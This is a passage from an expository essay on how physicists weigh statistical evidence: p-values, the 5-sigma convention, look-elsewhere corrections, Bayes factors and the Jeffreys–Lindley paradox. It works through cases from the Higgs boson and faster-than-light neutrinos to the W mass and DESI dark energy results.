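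| 4 sigma | 0.000032 | 500 | 32 | 6% |
| 5 sigma | 0.00000029 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.06% |

At 3 sigma, almost three quarters of the apparent discoveries are false, although the p-value is about 0.1 percent. The table assumes that half of the real effects are detected at each threshold, which favors the stricter thresholds because detecting half at 5 sigma takes stronger signals or more data. If real signals reach 3 sigma half the time, they reach 5 sigma only 2.3 percent of the time, and 1.2 percent of the 5-sigma results are false.

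The share of false alarms also depends on the assumed base rate. If half of all searches were looking for something real, only 0.27 percent of the 3-sigma results would be false. Lyons notes that, among experiments that reject a hypothesis at the 5 percent level, the fraction that are wrong could be anything from zero to one even if the p-values are correct. He is answering critics of p-values who complain that this fraction is far more than 5 percent.

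### Ninety-nine percent sure at HERA

In 1997 two experiments at HERA, an electron–proton collider in Hamburg, found more very violent collisions than the Standard Model predicted. Their combined p-value was about 1 percent. The laboratory, DESY, announced that the data had "a probability of less than one percent to come from Standard Model" processes, and the Italian nuclear physics institute put the probability of a statistical fluctuation below 1 percent. Newspapers naturally concluded that scientists were practically certain they had found new physics, but it was a false alarm.

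D'Agostini found that most of the people he talked to struggled to see what was wrong with these statements. When he asked his colleagues to bet on the discovery, most would not accept even odds, so they did not themselves believe it was 99 percent likely to be real. They still favoured publishing, because they might share in the credit for a Nobel Prize if the effect was real and would lose almost nothing if it was not.

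Their refusal to bet implies a prior. If new physics would produce such an excess half the time and chance would do so 1 percent of the time, the result multiplies the odds on new physics by 50. Someone who still thinks new physics is less likely than not must have given it a prior probability below about 2 percent. If the laboratory had published a prior like that beside its p-value, journalists could have seen that physicists still expected the excess to disappear.

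The mistake happened again in 2011, when physicists on the CDF experiment at Fermilab reported an unexpected bump at 3.2 sigma. Fermilab's newsletter put the chance that a fluctuation had mimicked the effect at less than 1 in 1,375, and a news site wrote that "this result has a 99.7 percent chance of being correct". According to D'Agostini, almost no experts believed in the bump.

### Why five sigma

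The 5-sigma rule comes from the 1960s, when physicists found dozens of short-lived particles as bumps in histograms. They looked at many histograms and rarely knew in advance where a bump should appear. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recounts that Arthur Rosenfeld, a physicist at Berkeley, estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would then produce about 135 bumps a year at 3 sigma and three at 4 sigma, but only one every 35 years at 5 sigma. Rosenfeld also suspected that physicists made their selections after seeing the data. He wrote that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm" to turn a small fluctuation into 4 or 5 sigma. In 1968 he advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma, and experimenters to treat anything less as a reason to repeat the experiment.

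Physicists also want protection against underestimated systematic errors. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, considers a 5-sigma result whose uncertainty is mostly systematic. If the true uncertainty is twice the estimate, the result is only 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) suggests that chance stops being a believable explanation near 3 sigma, provided physicists have allowed for the number of places they searched. Beyond that, the question is whether the cause is new physics or an uncontrolled systematic effect.

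A further reason is that physicists trust the Standard Model more than any particular speculation, so they ask for stronger evidence before giving it up. Lyons calls this the "subconscious Bayes' factor". It is Bayesian reasoning with an unstated prior, although the rule it supports looks frequentist.

The 5-sigma rule has not prevented every false claim. One group reported discovering a "pentaquark", a particle made of five quarks, at 5.6 sigma and later retracted the claim. Lyons thinks it would be worth checking whether 5-sigma claims have been wrong less often than 4-sigma ones.

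### Correcting for the places searched

When physicists search a range of masses, they distinguish two p-values. The local one is the probability of such a large excess at the mass where they saw it. The global one is the probability of an equally significant excess anywhere in the range, which is larger. This is the look-elsewhere effect. If there are $N$ independent places where a fluctuation could occur,

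$$p_{\text{global}}=1-(1-p_{\text{local}})^N\approx N\,p_{\text{local}}$$

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. Barlow illustrates the effect with a histogram of random, flat data in which readers think they see peaks. With 100 bins, the probability that at least one has a local p-value below 1 percent is 63 percent.

Neighbouring masses are not independent, because a detector blurs them together. Physicists therefore simulate many data sets without a signal, scan each one for its smallest local p-value, and count how often it is at least as small as the one they observed. Near 5 sigma this would take many millions of simulations. Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells published a shortcut in 2010. It uses a test statistic $q$ that equals the square of the local significance, and needs only the average number of times, $N_0$, that $q$ rises through some low level $q_0$ during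 a scan of background alone:

$$p_{\text{global}}\approx p_{\text{local}}+N_0\,e^{-(q-q_0)/2}$$

A few dozen simulations are enough to estimate $N_0$. If $q$ rises through the 1-sigma level five times per scan on average ($N_0=5$), a local 4-sigma peak has a global p-value of $0.00003+5e^{-7.5}=0.0028$, or 2.8 sigma.

The look-elsewhere correction depends on how "elsewhere" is defined, which could be any reasonable mass, any part of the present analysis, or everything that thousands of collaborators are studying. Lyons recommends always giving the global p-value for at least the range of reasonable masses, and choosing the procedure before seeing the data. Neither step corrects for physicists who keep taking data until an interesting 3-sigma excess grows to 5 sigma.

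### A threshold for each claim

Lyons objects to a single threshold because the reasons for it apply so unevenly. Some experiments measure one number and have no look-elsewhere effect, so it makes no sense to penalise them for other people's histograms. He proposes a graded list, from which these are examples:

| Claim | Degree of surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
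| Top quarks produced singly | None | None | 3 sigma |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Yes | None | 4 sigma |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Unknown mass | 5 sigma |
| Gravitational waves | None | Enormous | 7 sigma |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very large | 7 sigma |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | None | Above 8 sigma |

The Standard Model predicted that top quarks would sometimes appear singly, and physicists already knew the top quark's mass, so it would have been surprising not to find them. Lyons offers his numbers to start a discussion, not as rules, and admits that the difficulty is getting people to agree on an alternative.

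Lyons's scheme improves on a uniform threshold because it makes the priors explicit, but it still combines separate problems in one number. A global p-value already accounts for the range of masses searched, so a physicist who also raises the threshold for that reason corrects for it twice. Lyons himself would rather allow for systematic errors directly than demand more sigmas from everyone. He quotes Cousins's recommendation to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to reduce a result to 5 sigma, and then to ask whether errors of that size are plausible.

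### Cousins's defence

In March 2016, the American Statistical Association warned scientists about the misuse of p-values. Its director said it had never before in its 177 years made explicit recommendations on such a basic matter. D'Agostini (2016), in *The Waves and the Sigmas*, considered the warning too mild. He thinks people will go on misreading p-values because they want to know how probable a hypothesis is, and conventional statistics does not assign probabilities to hypotheses.

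Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, agrees that a p-value alone is a very incomplete summary, but he denies that physicists use it alone. They almost always publish the measured size of an effect with a confidence interval. Readers can then judge the result from these and the p-value, using their own priors and their own view of how serious a mistake would be. He does not believe that experienced physicists react automatically to 5 sigma, although he suspects that some colleagues have forgotten where the number came from and apply it without much thought.

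Cousins argues that particle physics is an exception to the claim, common among critics from other fields, that no null hypothesis is exactly true and a large enough sample will therefore always reject it. Physicists have good reason to think that some of their null hypotheses hold far more precisely than anyone can measure. Quantum mechanics also supplies random samples of identical particles, so the Poisson formula can be trustworthy far into its tails. Tiny deviations are also worth knowing about. In the 1970s, physicists at Stanford measured a left–right asymmetry of about 1 part in 10,000 in scattered electrons, which confirmed the theory that unifies electromagnetism with the weak force.

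He also points out that Bayesians do not agree on a replacement. Bayes factors depend on how widely the prior spreads over the possible sizes of an effect, even when there is plenty of data. Berger and Bernardo, two leading advocates of "objective" priors, test hypotheses in fundamentally different ways.

This is a strong defence of publishing p-values, because readers can combine them, at least roughly, with almost any prior. It is a weaker defence of the 5-sigma rule, which Cousins calls a myth when people treat it as automatic. Even D'Agostini grants that p-values "often work" and are useful as alarm bells, such as when an experiment is starting up. A small p-value usually means that some other hypothesis would have made the data much more probable. He argues that if nobody finds that hypothesis believable, the p-value is irrelevant, however small it is.

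### The Higgs boson

On 4 July 2012, physicists from ATLAS and CMS announced a new particle with a mass near 125 GeV. Both experiments had reached a local significance of 5 sigma in their two most powerful decay modes combined, although the figure for CMS fell to 4.9 when its physicists added other modes, as they had planned. In the paper that CMS published later that summer, a local significance of 5.0 sigma fell to 4.6 or 4.5 after correction for the range of masses searched, depending on the range used. On a strict reading, CMS had therefore missed the 5 sigma threshold, but this hardly mattered because ATLAS had independent data with an excess at about the same mass.

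Six days after the announcement, the statistician Tony O'Hagan, prompted by Dennis Lindley, sent three deliberately provocative questions to a mailing list of Bayesian statisticians. He asked why physicists demanded such extreme evidence when the Higgs boson was not improbable and a false announcement would not be a disaster. He also asked whether anyone had told them what bad science their frequentist analysis was, and whether even this p-value could be illusory, given that a test on a huge sample will reject almost any null hypothesis.

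*Higgs Boson* summarises what O'Hagan learned from more than thirty replies. Several defended the caution, saying that after 45 years and billions of dollars, the field could have lost its credibility and funding if it had to retract the claim. Others explained that physicists had tried many masses, and that a cable fault had recently produced a false result about neutrinos. One physicist remarked that personal probabilities are poorly suited to a paper with thousands of signatories. A reply in *more on statistical reasoning and higgs* (2012), signed "LL", called 5 sigma an "unfortunate tradition" that journal editors apply more readily than physicists do. On the third question, the collider's sample was smaller than it seemed, because the final selections contained only tens to thousands of events.

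O'Hagan concluded that the threshold was a "fudge". He thought physicists would gladly announce a discovery at a probability of 99.99 percent if they could justify that figure rigorously. Because they cannot, they ask for an absurdly high significance to cover whatever their analysis leaves out. A Bayesian analysis would need priors for the signal and the background and, hardest of all, a way to quantify everything that could have gone wrong. He regretted that leading statisticians had not been involved from the start, but the difficulty he described explains why physicists still use the threshold.

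A stated prior would have supported an earlier announcement of the Higgs boson. Most particle physicists would have bet that it existed long before 2012, and for someone who starts at even odds, 3 sigma is already strong evidence. D'Agostini is confident that CDF's physicists could have claimed discovery of the particle with a Bayesian analysis, because earlier measurements had narrowed down its mass.

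A physicist can be confident that a particle exists and still give a low prior probability to any particular mass. In November 2000, physicists at LEP saw hints of a Higgs boson at 115 GeV, with a p-value of 0.004, and asked colleagues to help them stop CERN from closing the collider. D'Agostini wrote back to ask whether they "REALLY" felt 99.6% sure, and put the correct probability at a few percent. Spreading the prior over the possible masses has much the same effect here as a look-elsewhere correction. The Higgs boson turned out to be about 10 GeV heavier, out of LEP's reach at the energy it was running.

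### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 61 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical error was 6.9 nanoseconds and the estimated systematic error 7.4, which made the result 6 sigma, enough to count as a discovery by the usual rule. There was no look-elsewhere effect, since the experiment compared one speed with another.

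The team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got nearly the same result. Early in 2012 they found that a badly connected optical fibre in the timing system had delayed a clock signal, and the effect disappeared once they corrected for the delay.

No threshold offers much protection against a fault like this. With unlimited data, the statistical error would have vanished and the significance risen to 8.2 sigma, passing even the threshold of "above 8" that Lyons suggests for this claim. The p-value ruled out chance, given the stated errors, but it could not distinguish new physics from a mistake, as a stated prior can. Suppose a physicist assigned a prior probability of one in a million to neutrinos travelling this much faster than light, and one in a hundred to an unnoticed timing fault of the right size. Both would explain the early arrival equally well, so the data leave the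 odds between them at 10,000 to 1 in favour of a fault. The numbers are invented, but most physicists seem to have reasoned this way, and D'Agostini bet against the result in 2011.

### The 750 GeV excess

In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV. Nobody had predicted a particle there, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the excess. The table gives the significances from the papers the two collaborations prepared in the first half of 2016.

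| Experiment | Local significance | Global significance | Ratio of p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma | about 370 |
| CMS | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma | about 160 |

ATLAS calculated that a fluctuation with a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing at one given place had an almost 2 percent chance of appearing somewhere in the search. The excitement was still reasonable, because two separate experiments had peaks at nearly the same mass and the global figures do not account for that coincidence. The 5-sigma rule worked as Rosenfeld had intended. Neither collaboration claimed a discovery, and in August 2016 they reported that the excess was absent from a much larger data set.

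Considering priors would have tempered the theorists' enthusiasm. In *Bayes-factor of the ATLAS diphoton excess*, Fowlie (2016) calculated the Bayes factor, the number by which the ATLAS data should multiply the odds on a new particle. It peaked at about 7.7 in favour of the particle, then fell to about 0.7, slightly against, with the data of August 2016. A physicist who began with a probability of 1 in 1,000 should never have gone above 0.8 percent, while one who began at even odds would have reached 89 percent. The factor depends on the model of the particle, but D'Agostini, who had bet against the excess in 2015, thought a value around 10 gave sceptics no reason to change their minds substantially.

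### The mass of the W boson

In April 2022, CDF physicists published the most precise measurement yet of the mass of the W boson, which carries the weak force. They found $80{,}433.5\pm9.4$ MeV, while the Standard Model predicts about $80{,}357\pm6$ MeV. The difference is 7 sigma. Because the theory predicts a single value, this significance needs almost no correction for multiple comparisons. Dorigo (2022), in *Is The CDF W Mass Measurement A Nail In The SM Coffin?*, nevertheless concluded that it was not.

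The check that Cousins recommends shows how much the claim relied on the systematic error, which CDF's physicists put at 6.9 MeV. An error of 12.5 MeV, less than twice as large, would have reduced the result to 5 sigma, and one of 24 MeV to 3 sigma. The measurement requires knowing the momentum of electrons and muons to about 1 part in 10,000, so the physicists could conceivably have underestimated the error by a factor of two, but it would take a much larger mistake to eliminate the whole discrepancy.

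Later measurements at the Large Hadron Collider agreed with the Standard Model. In 2024, ATLAS physicists published an improved analysis of their older data that gave $80{,}366.5\pm15.9$ MeV, and CMS physicists reported $80{,}360.2\pm9.9$ MeV, with almost the same precision as CDF. If the errors of CDF and CMS are independent, their results are more than 5 sigma apart. Chance is not a believable explanation for that difference either, and both experiments measured the same mass, so at least one must have a larger systematic error than stated.

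In 2022 a reader could have allowed for this by assigning a prior to each explanation. Someone who gave a probability of 1 percent to new physics of the right size and 5 percent to a hidden error of the right size would have concluded that an error was five times as likely. The CMS result sharply raises the odds of an error, because new physics would have shifted the CMS measurement too.

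## Bayes factors and the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

With the W boson's mass, a reader could weigh new physics against a hidden error by comparing priors alone, because both explained the measurement equally well. Rival hypotheses usually don't, and a Bayesian then also needs the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the observed data $d$:

$$\frac{P(H_0\mid d)}{P(H_1\mid d)}=B\times\frac{P(H_0)}{P(H_1)},\qquad B=\frac{p(d\mid H_0)}{p(d\mid H_1)}$$

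Here $H_0$ is the null hypothesis and $H_1$ its rival.

The calculation is simplest when neither hypothesis has an adjustable parameter of interest. Soon after the discovery of the Higgs boson, CMS physicists tested whether its parity, which describes how its quantum state changes under mirror reflection, was positive or negative. By Cousins's figures, the data were about 16 times as probable under positive parity. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then have given negative parity a probability of about 6 percent, even though the p-value for negative parity was 0.0072.

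If the rival has an unknown parameter $\theta$, it gives the data a different probability for each value. A Bayesian averages these over the prior density $g(\theta)$:

$$p(d\mid H_1)=\int p(d\mid\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta$$

This average penalises flexible theories. Suppose a theory allows a new particle to have any of 100 masses, all equally probable beforehand. The data are 1,000 times as probable under one of these masses as under the null, and almost impossible under the other 99. Averaging over all 100 masses gives a Bayes factor of only about 10 to 1 in the theory's favour. Physicists call this hundredfold reduction an Occam penalty, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who advised against assuming more than necessary.

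The penalty does not simply count parameters. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, split the logarithm of the average into two terms:

$$\ln p(d\mid H_1)=\langle\ln\mathcal{L}\rangle-D$$

The first term is the log-likelihood averaged over the posterior, and $D$ measures how much the data narrowed the prior. If the data confine a parameter to a hundredth of the range allowed by a flat prior, $D$ is about $\ln 100$. A parameter that the data do not constrain adds nothing to $D$.

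### Does a hypothesis need a rival?

Data strictly refute a hypothesis only if they were impossible under it. In all other cases, D'Agostini argues, a hypothesis can lose probability only to a specified rival that gave the data a higher probability. He imagines that one of three random-number generators has produced the number 3:

| Generator | Probability density at 3 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
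| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.004 | 2.3% |
| Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 5 | 0.080 | 41% |
| Exponential, mean 2 | 0.112 | 57% |

The posteriors assume that the three generators were equally probable beforehand. A one-sided test would "exclude" the first generator at 99.87 percent confidence, although it has a 2.3 percent posterior probability of being the source. The second generator is centred exactly on 3 but is less probable than the third because it spreads its probability over a wider range.

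Frequentists reply that physicists often have no alternative hypothesis. A test of fit needs only the null hypothesis, so it can show that something is wrong before anyone has an explanation. D'Agostini accepts tests as warnings of this kind. A Bayes factor alone can also mislead. Cousins describes a measurement that falls between two predicted values, 5 standard deviations from one and 7 from the other. The Bayes factor favours the nearer prediction by $e^{(49-25)/2}$, or about 160,000 to 1, although a sensible physicist would doubt both predictions.

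Without a stated alternative, as Cousins points out, nobody can say which test of fit is best, and a popular one may be poor at detecting the error that matters. D'Agostini gives an example from Super-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector in Japan, whose physicists fitted three models to the same data. A good fit should have had a $\chi^2$, a measure of misfit, of about $40\pm9$. The models had 37.9, 49.1 and 52.4, so all three passed. The physicists nevertheless called the second and third disfavoured at 3.3 and 3.8 sigma. D'Agostini objected that converting differences in $\chi^2$ to sigmas in this way is suited to comparing values of one parameter, not separate models. But if the models are about equally flexible, his own method also strongly favours the first, with Bayes factors of roughly 270 to 1 over the second and 1,400 to 1 over the third.

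### A point against a wide range

Suppose the null hypothesis is that some effect has a size $\theta$ of exactly zero. The alternative allows any size, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $W$ centred on zero. An experiment with a Gaussian error $s$ measures $x$, which is $z=x/s$ standard deviations from zero. Under the null,

$$p(x\mid H_0)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}$$

Under the alternative, $x$ scatters around zero because of both the unknown effect and the measurement error, so the two variances add:

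$$p(x\mid H_1)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(W^2+s^2)}}\,e^{-x^2/2(W^2+s^2)}$$

If $W$ is much larger than both $s$ and $x$, the ratio of the two is

$$B\approx\frac{W}{s}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

The exponential is the likelihood ratio of the null to the best-fitting value of $\theta$, and $W/s$ is the Occam penalty. For a 5-sigma result the exponential is $3.7\times10^{-6}$. If $W/s$ is 100, the Bayes factor is about 2,700 to 1 against the null. If $W/s$ is 1,000,000, it is about 3.7 to 1 in favour of the null, although the p-value is the same.

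In the second case, the result was very improbable under both hypotheses. Under the null, a deviation of at least 5 standard deviations in either direction had a probability of 6 in 10 million. Under the alternative, effects hundreds of thousands of times larger than $s$ were likely, so a reading within 5 standard deviations of zero had a probability of 4 in a million.

The likelihood averaged over any prior cannot exceed the maximum likelihood. The Bayes factor against the null therefore cannot exceed $e^{z^2/2}$, which is 90 for a 3-sigma result.

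| Result | Highest possible with any prior | $W/s=100$ | $W/s=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 7.4 to 1 against the null | 14 to 1 for | 135,000 to 1 for |
| 3 sigma | 90 to 1 against | 1.1 to 1 for | 11,000 to 1 for |
| 4 sigma | 3,000 to 1 against | 30 to 1 against | 340 to 1 for |
| 5 sigma | 270,000 to 1 against | 2,700 to 1 against | 3.7 to 1 for |

A Bayes factor of 90 to 1 would require a prior concentrated entirely on the value the experiment found. D'Agostini asks who would trust a model tailored to the data in this way. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, a 3-sigma result can give at most 18 to 1. At 18 to 1, a physicist who initially gave the effect a 1 percent probability would raise it to about 16 percent.

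### The premises of the paradox

Jeffreys noticed in 1939 that p-values and Bayes factors change differently as a sample grows. Dennis Lindley presented this as a paradox in 1957. However small a p-value is, a Bayesian would take it as support for the null if the sample were large enough. M. S. Bartlett pointed out the same year that the answer also depends on the width of the prior, which Lindley had left out, and is therefore much more arbitrary.

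The conflict needs three premises:

1. The null is exactly true with some real probability, such as one half.
2. The alternative is spread over a range much wider than the measurement error.
3. The number of sigmas stays fixed while the measurement becomes more precise.

Without the first premise, a physicist might ask only whether $\theta$ is positive or negative. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that $\theta$ is negative after a 3-sigma positive result is 0.00135, the same as the one-sided p-value, so the paradox disappears. It also disappears if the alternative is a single value, as with the parity of the Higgs boson, because the likelihood no longer has to be averaged over a range of values.

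### Can a null hypothesis be exactly true?

Many statisticians think a point null hypothesis is rarely believable. Joseph Kadane wrote in 1987 that in about fifteen years of looking he had found only one null hypothesis he might seriously believe, in a test of an astrologer. Cousins replies that such statisticians "have evidently not been socializing with many HEP physicists" (HEP is high-energy physics).

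His main example is a 1980s experiment that looked for a neutral kaon decaying into a muon and an electron. Earlier experiments had shown that fewer than 1 in $10^8$ kaons decay this way, and the new one aimed for a sensitivity of 1 in $10^{12}$. The Standard Model, extended to let neutrinos change type, allowed the decay in perhaps 1 in $10^{17}$ kaons. The null was therefore not exactly zero, but the formula for $B$ applies as long as the null is much narrower than the measurement error. Proton decay is a more extreme case, since the Standard Model's rate contains a factor of about $10^{-187}$.

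Physicists expect a new theory to replace the Standard Model, but they also expect the Standard Model to hold as a limit of that theory, as Newton's mechanics holds at low speeds. Where the Standard Model predicts that a quantity is zero, the true value can therefore still be very close to zero.

Some null hypotheses in particle physics are only conveniences. The Standard Model predicts that a few in a billion $B_s$ particles decay into two muons. Physicists tested a rate of exactly zero, which almost nobody believed, and rejected it at 5 sigma, but they were interested in the measured rate. Assigning a probability of one half to a rate of zero would have been absurd in this case. For the forbidden kaon decay, one half would, if anything, have been too low, because Cousins himself put the probability that the decay occurs at all at about 1 percent.

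### How wide is the alternative?

David Cox objected to the second premise, arguing that people usually test whether an effect is zero when they think it is zero or fairly close to it. Bartlett suggested letting $W$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. The penalty $W/s$ would then stay constant, and so would the Bayes factor for a given number of sigmas.

Cousins finds no such link in particle physics, where physicists often use a general-purpose detector to look for effects of unknown size. For the kaon decay he would have put $W$ near $10^{-8}$, and the first version of the experiment reached an error of about $10^{-11}$. Because a rate cannot be negative, the prior is half of a Gaussian. The penalty is then a factor of about 500, so a 3.5 sigma signal would have left the odds almost unchanged.

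The penalty also depends on the shape of the prior. Cousins notes that many physicists think in factors of ten. If the prior were spread evenly over the factors of ten from $10^{-17}$ to $10^{-8}$, the penalty for a 5-sigma signal would be about 40 instead of 500. He doubts that talking in factors of ten reflects what physicists really believe, so neither number is clearly right.

Some Bayesians want a standard width. A common proposal, which goes back to Jeffreys, sets $W$ equal to the error of a single observation, so that $W/s=\sqrt n$. But the error in a modern experiment depends on selected collisions, several calibration samples and theoretical uncertainties, so it is unclear what $n$ would count. Cousins finds it puzzling to praise the Occam penalty as a virtue of Bayesian logic and then let the apparatus determine its size. This is the most serious difficulty for Bayes factors in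 particle physics, because the second premise often holds and there is no agreed rule for choosing the width.

### A fixed number of sigmas

Frequentist theory does not require a fixed threshold. Neyman and Pearson left it to the investigator to balance false alarms against missed effects, and later textbooks advise a stricter threshold for a hypothesis that people firmly believe. To keep the Bayes factor at 100 to 1 against the null, a physicist would need

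$$z=\sqrt{2\ln\left(100\,\frac{W}{s}\right)}$$

The threshold is 4.3 sigma when $W/s$ is 100 and 6.1 sigma when it is 1,000,000. It rises so slowly that the conflict seldom becomes extreme, and Jeffreys thought there was little difference in practice. The statistician I. J. Good proposed adjusting every p-value to a standard sample size of 100, but few people adopted this.

The third premise also describes a comparison between experiments, not what usually happens as one experiment collects data. If an effect is real and has reached 5 sigma, four times as much data will typically bring it to about 10 sigma. With $W/s$ rising from 100 to 200, the Bayes factor against the null then rises from 2,700 to more than $10^{19}$. If the null is true, the result fluctuates around zero and the Bayes factor in favour of the null grows roughly as $\sqrt n$. With unlimited data, the Bayesian therefore reaches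 the right answer in both cases, while someone using a fixed significance threshold keeps rejecting true null hypotheses at the same small rate.

Bernardo finds the method unacceptable anyway, because it will wrongly favour the null whenever the true effect is only a few standard errors from zero. He prefers to ask whether zero is compatible with the data, using the same prior as for estimation. For large samples, his measure of incompatibility approaches $(1+z^2)/2$, which depends only on the number of sigmas, $z$. This measure avoids the paradox but does not give the probability of the null.

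### Infinite priors and unlimited data

A prior that is flat from minus to plus infinity is improper, meaning that its total area is infinite. It often works well for estimating a parameter. If its height is $c$, then $c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. In a Bayes factor it appears only under the alternative:

$$B=\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s\,c}$$

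Since $c$ is arbitrary, so is $B$. Cutting the prior off at $-L$ and $+L$ fixes its height $c$ at $1/(2L)$, but $B$ is then proportional to $L$. A physicist could make any measurement favour the null by making $L$ large enough.

The same formula explains why more data do not remove a Bayes factor's dependence on a proper prior. The prior's height near the measured value, $g(x)$, takes the place of $c$. The prior's influence on an estimate fades as $s$ shrinks, as it did for the Z boson's mass, but its height remains in the Bayes factor, so doubling $W$ doubles $B$ however many events the sample contains. The statistician Robert Kass described such results as "contaminated by a constant that does not go away asymptotically".

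A hundredfold disagreement about $W$ can reverse the conclusion at 3 or 4 sigma. At 10 sigma it would make no practical difference, because the exponential term is about $10^{22}$ to 1 against the null.

### Is dark energy changing?

The most prominent current dispute of this kind is whether dark energy is constant or changes with time. The model with adjustable $w_0$ and $w_a$ allows it to change. DESI tests this by measuring distances with a regular pattern in the positions of galaxies. Physicists can calculate the pattern's true length from the microwave background. Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars with nearly the same brightness, provide additional distance measurements.

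In 2025 the DESI collaboration reported a preference of up to 4.2 sigma for dark energy that changes over time. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025) calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations of data in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, using DESI's own prior ranges for $w_0$ and $w_a$. Some of these combinations include a supernova catalogue (Pantheon+, Union3 or DES-SN5YR).

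| Data | DESI's significance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 1.7 sigma | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 sigma | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| The same with Pantheon+ | 2.8 sigma | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| The same with Union3 | 3.8 sigma | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| The same with DES-SN5YR | 4.2 sigma | 28 to 1 for changing |

The second row is a mild case of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, as Ong and colleagues (2026) argue. Letting dark energy change lowered $\chi^2$ by 12.5, so the best-fitting values made the data $e^{12.5/2}$, or about 520, times as probable as constant dark energy did. (This can exceed the limit of 90 to 1 at 3 sigma because that limit applies to one extra parameter, and this model has two.) The Bayes factor still favours constant dark energy by 1.8 to 1, so the Occam penalty must have been about 920.

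That penalty depends on prior ranges of $-3$ to 1 for $w_0$ and $-3$ to 2 for $w_a$. Narrowing the range for $w_0$ to between $-2$ and 0, as another group did, would roughly double the Bayes factor for changing dark energy and bring the odds close to even. Ong and colleagues regard this sensitivity to the prior as a useful safeguard against false discoveries. The safeguard would be better if the ranges came from a theory of dark energy, but DESI used them to estimate the parameters, where their width matters much less.

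They also checked whether the frequentist calculation was causing the disagreement. For DESI's data alone, they simulated a million data sets with constant dark energy and found a p-value of 0.066, compared with 0.093 from the usual approximation. The significance rose slightly, to 1.8 sigma, so the approximation did not cause the disagreement.

### The revised supernovae

The strongest evidence for changing dark energy in 2025 depended on the DES-SN5YR supernova catalogue. If dark energy is constant, those supernovae disagreed with DESI at 2.95 sigma, and much of the preference for changing dark energy arose because it could accommodate this disagreement. Ong and colleagues converted a statistic measuring the disagreement into a p-value, then corrected for having made 248 such comparisons. Their Bayesian analysis therefore relied on a frequentist check of whether its data sets agreed.

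In November 2025, Popovic, Shah and colleagues published DES-Dovekie, a recalibrated version of the catalogue, in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*. They used observations of white dwarf stars to compare telescopes more accurately and corrected an approximation for the effect of dust. They also found that rounding a weight from 0.33 to 0.3 had made the calibration uncertainty about 20 percent too small. With the new catalogue, DESI and the microwave background, the significance of the evidence for changing dark energy fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. The corresponding Bayes factor was about 5 to 1 in favour, which they called a weak preference.

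Ong and colleagues used the same supernovae and found a Bayes factor of 1.3 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy. They describe this as broadly consistent with the result of Popovic and colleagues, which was about 5 to 1 in favour of evolving dark energy. Neither result is strong evidence, but they favour opposite models and differ by a factor of about 7. Part of the difference comes from the priors. Popovic and colleagues chose narrower prior ranges, so the penalty reduced their improvement in fit, worth about 850 to 1, by a factor of only about 160. They also used more data on the microwave background.

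### Do the two methods agree?

Lahav and Shah argued in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (September 2026) that frequentist and Bayesian measures of evidence agree if suitable thresholds are applied to each. They put the current evidence against ΛCDM, the standard model with constant dark energy, at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, with the higher figure coming from an update of the Union3 catalogue. This is well short of 5 sigma, and they describe odds of 5 to 1 as "not something you would bet the house on". If the evidence reached 5 sigma, they expect the odds would exceed 1,000 to 1.

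That estimate holds under both groups' priors. With two extra parameters, 5 sigma means the best fit makes the data about 1.7 million times as probable as the null does. Dividing by a penalty of 160 leaves odds of 11,000 to 1, and dividing by 920 leaves 1,900 to 1. But the agreement depends on penalties of this size. In a search where $W/s$ is a million, a 5 sigma result would still favour the null.

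The claim that the methods agree is less secure at the present level of evidence. Lahav and Shah say that the 5 to 1 odds are robust to reasonable priors, but Ong and colleagues found no preference for dark energy that changes over time when they used priors that DESI also used. Lahav and Shah both helped write the supernova reanalysis, so their article is not independent support for its odds. Both groups agree that 3.2 sigma is not enough for a discovery.

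D'Agostini's demand for a specified rival matters here because $w_0$ and $w_a$ describe a curve, not a physical theory. In the best-fitting curve, dark energy's pressure-to-density ratio was below $-1$ in the past, which would mean that its density once increased as the universe expanded. The simplest theories of changing dark energy, called quintessence, do not allow this. The 5 to 1 odds therefore do not apply to quintessence, which would have a different Bayes factor.

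DESI has now collected spectra of 47 million galaxies and quasars, compared with the 14 million galaxies in the 2025 results. If dark energy is changing as the current fits suggest, the improvement in fit should grow much faster than the Occam penalty, and the choice of prior will matter less. But a false signal from an undetected calibration error would also become more statistically significant.

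## Forecasting what a planned experiment will find

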